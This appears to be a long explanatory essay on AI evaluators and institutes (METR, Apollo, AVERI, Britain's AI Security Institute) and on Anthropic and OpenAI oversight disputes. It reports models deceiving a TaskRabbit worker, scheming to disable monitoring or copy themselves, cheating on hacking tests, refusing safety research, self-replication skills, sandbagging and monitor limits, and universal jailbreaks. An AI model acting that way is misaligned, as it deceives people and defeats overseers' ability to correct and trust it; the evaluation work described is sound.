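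The researchers then matched each work conversation to the occupation whose workers usually do that task, and looked up the occupation's typical wage. Marketing managers earn about $80 an hour and editors $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as those about editors' tasks. But the relationship between wages and token use is noisy. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens.

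Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in the best-paid third of occupations as in the worst-paid third, and people took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic reasoned that if people stay this involved in the most valuable work, Claude seems to be helping them more than replacing them.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the comparison covers only ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for office tasks. It leaves out Claude Code, in which Claude works with much less supervision, so the researchers looked for human involvement only in the products where people are most involved. According to the same report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has one human prompt. Matching tasks to occupations also has limits, because a shopkeeper who asks for an advertising plan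 counts as doing a marketing manager's work even though the transcript doesn't show whether she would otherwise have hired one.

The report also includes a survey of a random sample of Claude users. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's recent sessions, which no outside economist could have done. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, although people who were already optimistic may simply have delegated more.

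Anthropic states that the sample does not represent the public. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees. The researchers also excluded people who rarely used Claude, so the results omit anyone who lost a job to AI and never used Claude.

The January report is better evidence of candour, because in it Anthropic lowered a favourable estimate of its own. The company had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. It then used two million transcripts from November 2025 to count how often Claude failed. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* explains that accounting for these failures reduced the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and that allowing for essential tasks AI cannot speed up reduced it further, to between 0.6 and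 0.8. These figures are already out of date because newer models fail less often.

### What the institute has told outsiders

The institute's most discussed publication, *When AI builds itself*, appeared in June 2026 and relies partly on unpublished Anthropic data. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. It also polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

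The institute also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher working with Claude had chosen the wrong next step, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from a November 2025 model as better 51 per cent of the time, and the answer from an April 2026 model as better 64 per cent of the time. Because the institute had picked cases where the researcher made a mistake, the result does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. The improvement over five months is more informative, although it relies on Claude as the judge.

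Anthropic concluded in a report that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most powerful AI. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* in the Hindustan Times suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop catching up, but judges that Anthropic's leaders seem sincere. Their worries predate the company's success. But in the report Anthropic also told investors that Claude was extremely useful, so publishing it took less courage than its subject suggests.

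Later work has been less positive about AI's effects on workers. In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Few companies would let economists publish such findings about their own workforce. But Anthropic is not a typical employer, and the timing alone cannot prove that AI caused the change in hiring.

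Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, based on work by Korinek and colleagues, finds that knowledge workers' wages and job prospects would suffer if AI produced record growth. In July the company committed $200 million to outside research on how to prepare for such effects, according to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The money will pay for work the institute could not do alone, but it may also make some of the best-qualified critics less eager to criticise the company.

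All these findings are compatible with selling a powerful product. The institute would face a harder test if it found that Anthropic should delay a profitable model, or that the company's policy proposals are too weak. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the proposals are too weak. His *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, only the commerce secretary could ask for an order to halt the training of a dangerous model, a single court in Washington would decide, and each order would expire after 45 days. The institute's agenda includes the question of who should be able to slow an intelligence explosion. If Wiblin describes the draft correctly, Anthropic's lobbyists were already promoting an answer that would make it difficult for the government to do so.

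### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. People can read this reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful, and Korbak and Balesni wanted companies to avoid designs that would hide more of it.

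The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the investigation to a 1 September article claiming that a new OpenAI model revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing secret designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies giving any to the press.

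Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of the company Hugging Face in July. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak writes that managers told him, without giving details, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he adds. He believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thoughts.

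Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, so the reason for Wang's dismissal is unclear.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter and denies punishing them for speaking out. It also agreed with much of the letter, which asked OpenAI to let outside safety assessors work inside the company and to keep its models' reasoning readable.

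Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't publish for legal reasons, and it says it had not approved the use of Signal. The researchers may also have broken a rule that managers would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record.

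*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three dismissed researchers feared the company's statements had discouraged open disagreement about safety. In a letter, they asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Until it does, cautious employees will avoid such organisations altogether, even if the dismissals were justified.

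### Whether to leave

On 8 October, the day the three published their letter, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. In *Bengio* (2026), he admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He argues that the companies' safety research is not slowing a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to release. Their chief executives warn of catastrophe but feel bound by shareholders and competitors. Bengio wants researchers to join groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting as well as giving moral advice, though the advice may still be right.

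The best reason to stay at an AI company, which Bengio concedes, is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Because Korbak worked at OpenAI, he could argue internally for METR to get more access. If a company's most worried employees leave, it may also replace them with people who worry less, and continue at the same speed.

The economist Albert Hirschman examined this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who might leave. But if the most outspoken people leave first, nobody remains to complain. Wiblin makes a similar argument about AI companies, which depend on scarce staff and fear that employees will decide they work for the bad guys.

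The events of September 2026 fit this account quite well. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned of the risk of extinction. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) points out that researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI research. But endorsing the idea is easy, and Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own work safe. People who think this way don't use their access to change much.

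Bengio's advice seems strongest for researchers whose work mainly makes a model easier to sell, and weakest for those who can delay a release or get evidence to outsiders. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and explains that he is moving to METR. He may not lose much access, because in October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. However, Anthropic told its employees not to share its model designs, the kind of secret OpenAI had suspected its three researchers of leaking.

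## METR and the independent testing of models

METR is a charity that tests AI models independently of the companies that build them. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, started the team in 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic let it test early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before release. In one exercise, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The team concluded that the versions it tested could not yet copy themselves to new computers and keep running without help. In December 2023 the team became a separate charity and took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

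Barnes's group also proposed that a company should decide in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, then test its models for those abilities. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and many other developers have since adopted their own. METR later used Anthropic's policy to criticise the company.

### Money and free access

Donations provide most of METR's funding. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED, and its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR does not name Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, among its donors. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile for grant-makers,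 puts METR's 2025 revenue at $13.6 million and its operating budget at $8.2 million, and no single source provided half of the revenue.

METR takes no money from AI companies. According to its *Why donate?*, it also refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of companies building the most advanced models. Barnes earlier described a looser rule, under which METR would accept donations from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as they came to less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes sense because an employee with shares in a company can gain from a favourable assessment, much as the company does.

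Developers let METR use their models for free, which Barnes listed among METR's conflicting incentives. If a company ended this free access, METR could pay for ordinary use of its public models, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased ones.

METR's website lists more than two dozen technical staff and six operations staff, as well as leaders and policy staff. The technical staff include Ryan Greenblatt, whose messages with three OpenAI researchers figured in their dismissal. Barnes has said that fundraising limits METR's hiring because AI companies offer such high salaries.

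### How the time horizon works

In March 2025 METR proposed measuring models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it. This measure is easier to relate to work than an exam score, because a model that scores 70 per cent on an exam may or may not be able to do a morning's work.

The researchers first ask people with relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and time those who succeed. The shortest take seconds and the longest take many hours. The researchers then run the model on the same tasks, usually several times each, and record how often it succeeds. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

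$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because of the logarithms, doubling a task from one hour to two counts the same as doubling it from ten hours to twenty.

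Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, half of those that take an hour and 20 per cent of those that take four hours. A curve with *h* at 60 minutes and *β* at 0.7 fits these results almost exactly, so the model's time horizon is one hour. An hour halved twice is 15 minutes, so for the 15-minute tasks the exponent is −0.7 × 2, or −1.4, and the formula gives 0.80.

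The same curve shows that this model's 80 per cent horizon is only 15 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an unofficial guide, describes the 80 per cent figure as more useful for deciding how much work to leave unchecked. Both figures refer to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them much sooner. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR gave a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes of human working time.

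METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the best public models had reached horizons of 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A reader can check that rate roughly. The best model's horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over 20 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the horizon to about 47 hours over the same period.

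The rough calculation uses only two models, so an error in either estimate distorts the answer. METR reduces this problem by fitting a trend through many models. The two estimates also come from different sets of tasks, because Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder ones. If the March 2025 model would have managed only 36 minutes on the new tasks, the same two models would show the horizon growing 45-fold and doubling every 3.6 months. Without running the old model on the new tasks, nobody can tell how much of the apparent change comes from the models rather than the tasks.

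METR had to change the tasks because models were solving nearly all the old ones. If a model rarely fails, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is longer than most of the tasks tested, so the estimate depends on a few very long ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. METR had already increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in January 2026. Such tasks are expensive to add because timing one person on a 30-hour task takes most of a working week.

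### Does it measure work?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to show what AI can do in a real job. A program has to be able to mark the answers, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. The model works alone, seldom has to manage limited resources, and rarely faces serious consequences for a mistake. Witkin took these points from the limitations listed in METR's own paper. METR had also rated its tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones but were improving on them about as fast as on the others.

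Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, many of them its own contacts. The choice of people does affect the times. In one comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who regularly maintained it. A task that takes a capable newcomer 27 hours might therefore take an employee who knows the system only an afternoon.

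But this kind of error mostly affects the level of the curve and has much less effect on its slope. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, the forecast date for reaching a given horizon would be off by about a year. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of the measure's inventors has answered the critics and thinks its central findings still hold.

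This defence works only if the error stays constant. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's work inside the companies, and finds much shorter horizons than METR's chart implies. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because real work is messier than a test and Naam emphasises the stricter 80 per cent standard. However, he also finds that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A few months of data from one company aren't conclusive, but they are a good reason not to use the chart to predict when AI will replace employees.

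METR's November update added tasks without a clear right answer. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can mark the answers immediately, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

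### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR can measure a model's time horizon just by running the model. But to find out whether AI is speeding up AI development, it needed inside access to an AI company, which it got gradually.

METR began by reading drafts, and in October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted versions of its report. The following May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a later report's conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk.

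Anthropic still had the right to veto some reviews as late as October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their work but removed nothing. An unused veto can still make an evaluator cautious, and the public cannot count the reviews that a company has stopped.

METR's largest investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees. The team also saw test results for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, and figures on how much each Anthropic team used AI. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.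 Anthropic did not pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

The team used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025. They improved 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that the rate had about doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

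METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier results had understated its models' abilities, or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the comparison period, which would make any later progress look fast.

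METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 per cent came from using AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and its own 2025 trial gave it good reason to. In that trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved enormously since, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. Researchers who write code 12 times faster may also still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

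### What METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and indicate which of them depended on the missing evidence. One conclusion was that METR had seen no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident of this because its view had changed several times.

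Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That danger is real if rapid progress is itself the problem, but the argument is also convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions it justifies.

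Readers therefore have to trust METR. Some evidence supports this trust, since its staff had not expected to find much acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But a doubled rate of progress was unlikely to hurt a company about to sell shares. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report. METR could only request information, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment had subpoena power, though it never used it.

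In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the company's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

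By then METR and Anthropic had agreed on better terms for future work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic commits to closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model designs. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but can still make narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

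Other evaluators have weaker terms. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, where the biosecurity charity SecureBio began, an evaluator needs permission to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what any reviewer could publish. They also choose their reviewers, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it accepts no fee.

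### Apollo Research and AVERI

Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn co-founded in London in 2023, focuses more narrowly on testing whether models scheme, or secretly pursue aims their developers do not intend. In a 2024 experiment, its researchers gave models a goal, then let them find documents suggesting that the developers would replace them with a model that had a different goal. Some models tried to switch off the supposed monitoring or copy themselves to another server. The researchers had designed the situation to provoke scheming, so the experiment shows that the models could scheme but gives little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

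Apollo's results have affected at least one release. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because that version deceived people so readily. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version after further training. Apollo and OpenAI then trained the o3 model to avoid covert misbehaviour, which fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the model recognised the test, and giving evaluators more access to the company does not solve this problem.

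Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to design an auditing system for the whole industry, which neither METR nor Apollo had set out to do. It launched in January 2026 with $7.5 million. AVERI has proposed levels of assurance that range from limited outside testing to checks strong enough for rival governments to rely on, but it does not audit companies itself. With these levels, a buyer could see when two models with "independent" audits had received very different scrutiny. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) covers its part in a related effort, AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, access and openness.

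### From invitations to audits

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House agreement to use independent evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Illinois went further that July, when it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

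Another proposal would have governments license private organisations to do the checking. Jack Clark, who now leads the Anthropic Institute, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield described such a system in 2019. The government would set the results it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. A 2025 California bill, which stalled in committee, would have let the state's attorney general approve these organisations and given the developers they certified some protection against lawsuits.

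Licensing could bring in expertise that governments struggle to hire. But if developers can choose among several verifiers, the most lenient one may get the most customers. The government must be able to recognise verifiers that are too lenient and withdraw their licences, so it still needs many experts of its own. Legal protection makes leniency more harmful, because a careless certificate could deprive an injured person of compensation.

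Financial auditing has the same weakness, since companies pay the firms that check their accounts. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, then collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and forbidding them to sell most consulting services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but the law made independent directors, instead of the managers whose figures are under review, responsible for choosing them.

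An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are paid greatly affects the accuracy of their reports. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories to receive an assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund while a regulator assigned the auditors. METR's dependence on donations protects it from pressure to please the companies it tests, but donors may not want to pay for compulsory annual audits of every large developer.

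Anthropic prefers to compare METR with the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, finds the comparison unfavorable. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades, and that six people will struggle just to read what an AI company produces. Bank examiners also work for the government and do not need the bank's consent.

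Even a well-paid and well-staffed auditor needs a standard to audit against. An accountant can check a company's books against detailed rules, and a pollution inspector has a legal limit and a meter. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI has no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies seldom make claims about this that are precise enough to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, therefore thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "auditing". Researchers need to see one another's evidence to develop better standards, and Anthropic's redactions withheld much of the best evidence about its own acceleration.

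## Government testing institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere

Britain and the United States both announced institutes for testing AI in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit. The summit was held at Bletchley Park, where Michie and Good had broken codes during the Second World War. A government could give its testers a legal right to inspect AI companies, like that of the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares METR, but neither Britain nor the United States did.

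Both institutes therefore had to ask companies for access, much as METR does. They had some advantages over a charity, since taxes funded them instead of donors and their staff could consult colleagues who know secret details about weapons and hacking. Three years later, the British institute is the best-funded body of its kind, while the American one has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

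### From taskforce to institute

Britain had started a few months earlier, in April 2023, when the government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an article asking companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". Hogarth later reported that when he arrived in June, the responsible department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI. The taskforce recruited from companies and universities and brought in outside testers, including the team that became METR. In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair.

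The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, still recruits from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also worked there. By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, roughly ten times METR's operating budget. It also had priority access to public supercomputers that cost over £1.5 billion.

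In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not work on bias or free speech, which left AI Now's main subjects to others. The new name was probably also easier to defend to the American government. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration.

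RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a London defence think tank, treats the change as a small part of "securitisation", in which officials come to see a subject as so grave a threat that fewer people may decide about it, with less debate and disclosure. The description fits later events in Washington better than it fits the British institute, which published more after the change than before. The institute also continued to study whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, a subject that has little to do with the security services' work.

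### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It usually begins with a company agreeing to let the institute use a model, often before its release. The company sometimes turns off the filters that block dangerous requests. Testers need the model both with and without the filters to learn what it can do and how well the filters work.

The institute's researchers start with automated tests of hundreds of questions, which give a quick idea of the model's knowledge. In longer tasks, the model writes a full plan for a laboratory experiment, or works as an agent that uses software tools to break into a simulated computer network. The researchers usually run each task ten times, since a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. Specialists also try to prompt the model into breaking its rules. In the most expensive studies, the institute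 randomly gives some novices a model and others only the internet, then compares how well they do.

A model can score low because its testers used it badly. An agent depends on a "scaffold", the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long job. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving its scaffold and raised one model's success on a set of hacking tasks by almost ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about an eighth as much text as the older one to reach a 25 per cent success rate. Cheating can make a high score misleading. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so its staff have to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

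The institute then reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic that uncovered dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse. The institute sometimes publishes results itself. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but that version and one other model frequently refused to help with safety research.

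Ilott, the institute's former director, and Leung, its chief technology officer, stress in *Our First Year* that these tests are "not 'government safety certificates'". The institute never declares a model safe, and it keeps some results secret because they contain sensitive material. This is sensible, but a company can still mention that the government tested its model, and a customer may take that as approval.

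The company also decides whether and when to submit a model. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung expected the government to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they considered critical to its power and independence. By the summer of 2026 the institute still had no direct regulatory powers.

### What two years of tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 models. In late 2023 the best models rarely completed hacking tasks suited to a person with less than a year's experience. Two years later the best models completed half of these tasks, and one had completed a task meant for people with over ten years' experience.

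The institute also measured time horizons in hacking with METR's method, but used experts' estimates of how long the tasks take people. It found that the horizon doubled about every eight months, and in 2026 it reported that the doubling had sped up. The report's description of more realistic attacks became outdated even faster. In December 2025 models mostly struggled with the second and third of nine steps in one simulated network. By the following spring, two models had completed one of the institute's multi-step attacks.

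According to the report, models outperformed people with doctorates in biology and chemistry by up to 60 per cent. That percentage is relative to the experts' score, which was only 38 per cent on the biology questions, so a result 60 per cent better is a score of about 61 per cent. The models had a larger lead in giving advice on failed biology experiments, where experts scored 44 per cent and the best models scored over 80 per cent.

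One study asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded (odds of one to four), this would correspond to a success rate of about 54 per cent in the AI group. That is a large effect, though someone with a feasible plan would still have to carry out the laboratory work.

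The testers also looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, and found one for every system they tested. This took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. That is real progress, but both figures are for biological misuse, which companies guard against most closely. In a separate comparison, a jailbreak for biology took five hours, while one for other harmful requests to the same model took ten minutes.

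The institute did not name the models or their makers because it wanted to describe trends rather than rank companies. It also withheld details that could help criminals. It needs every company's consent, which gives it another obvious reason not to rank them. As a result, customers who want to avoid the ten-minute model cannot find out which one it was.

#### Copying itself

The report includes results on self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. METR's founders had looked for the same ability in GPT-4. The institute built 20 tasks that test steps in the process, such as passing a bank's identity checks or renting computing power, and tracked the results on 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

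A model's chance of escaping was lower than 60 per cent, because the tasks are simplified versions of single steps, and an escaping model would have to complete a series of them unnoticed. The best scores for the four stages were 80 per cent for obtaining a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), 84 for obtaining computing power, 46 for installing the copy and 70 for keeping it running. If these scores were the chances of passing each stage, and success at one did not affect the next, a model would complete all four about 22 per cent of the time. Even this estimate is too high, because real companies and banks have better defences than the tests.

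The tests also measured ability, since the testers had told the models what to do. The institute had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to. The results do show that models had learned most of the separate skills in a little over two years, so their inability to copy themselves was becoming a poor reason to consider them safe.

The institute also looked for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. But the monitor could read only what the models wrote, and in other experiments it had become less accurate as the tasks got harder. The search is therefore only modest evidence that the models were not sandbagging,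 and such evidence would be weaker still if companies built models that write down less of their reasoning.

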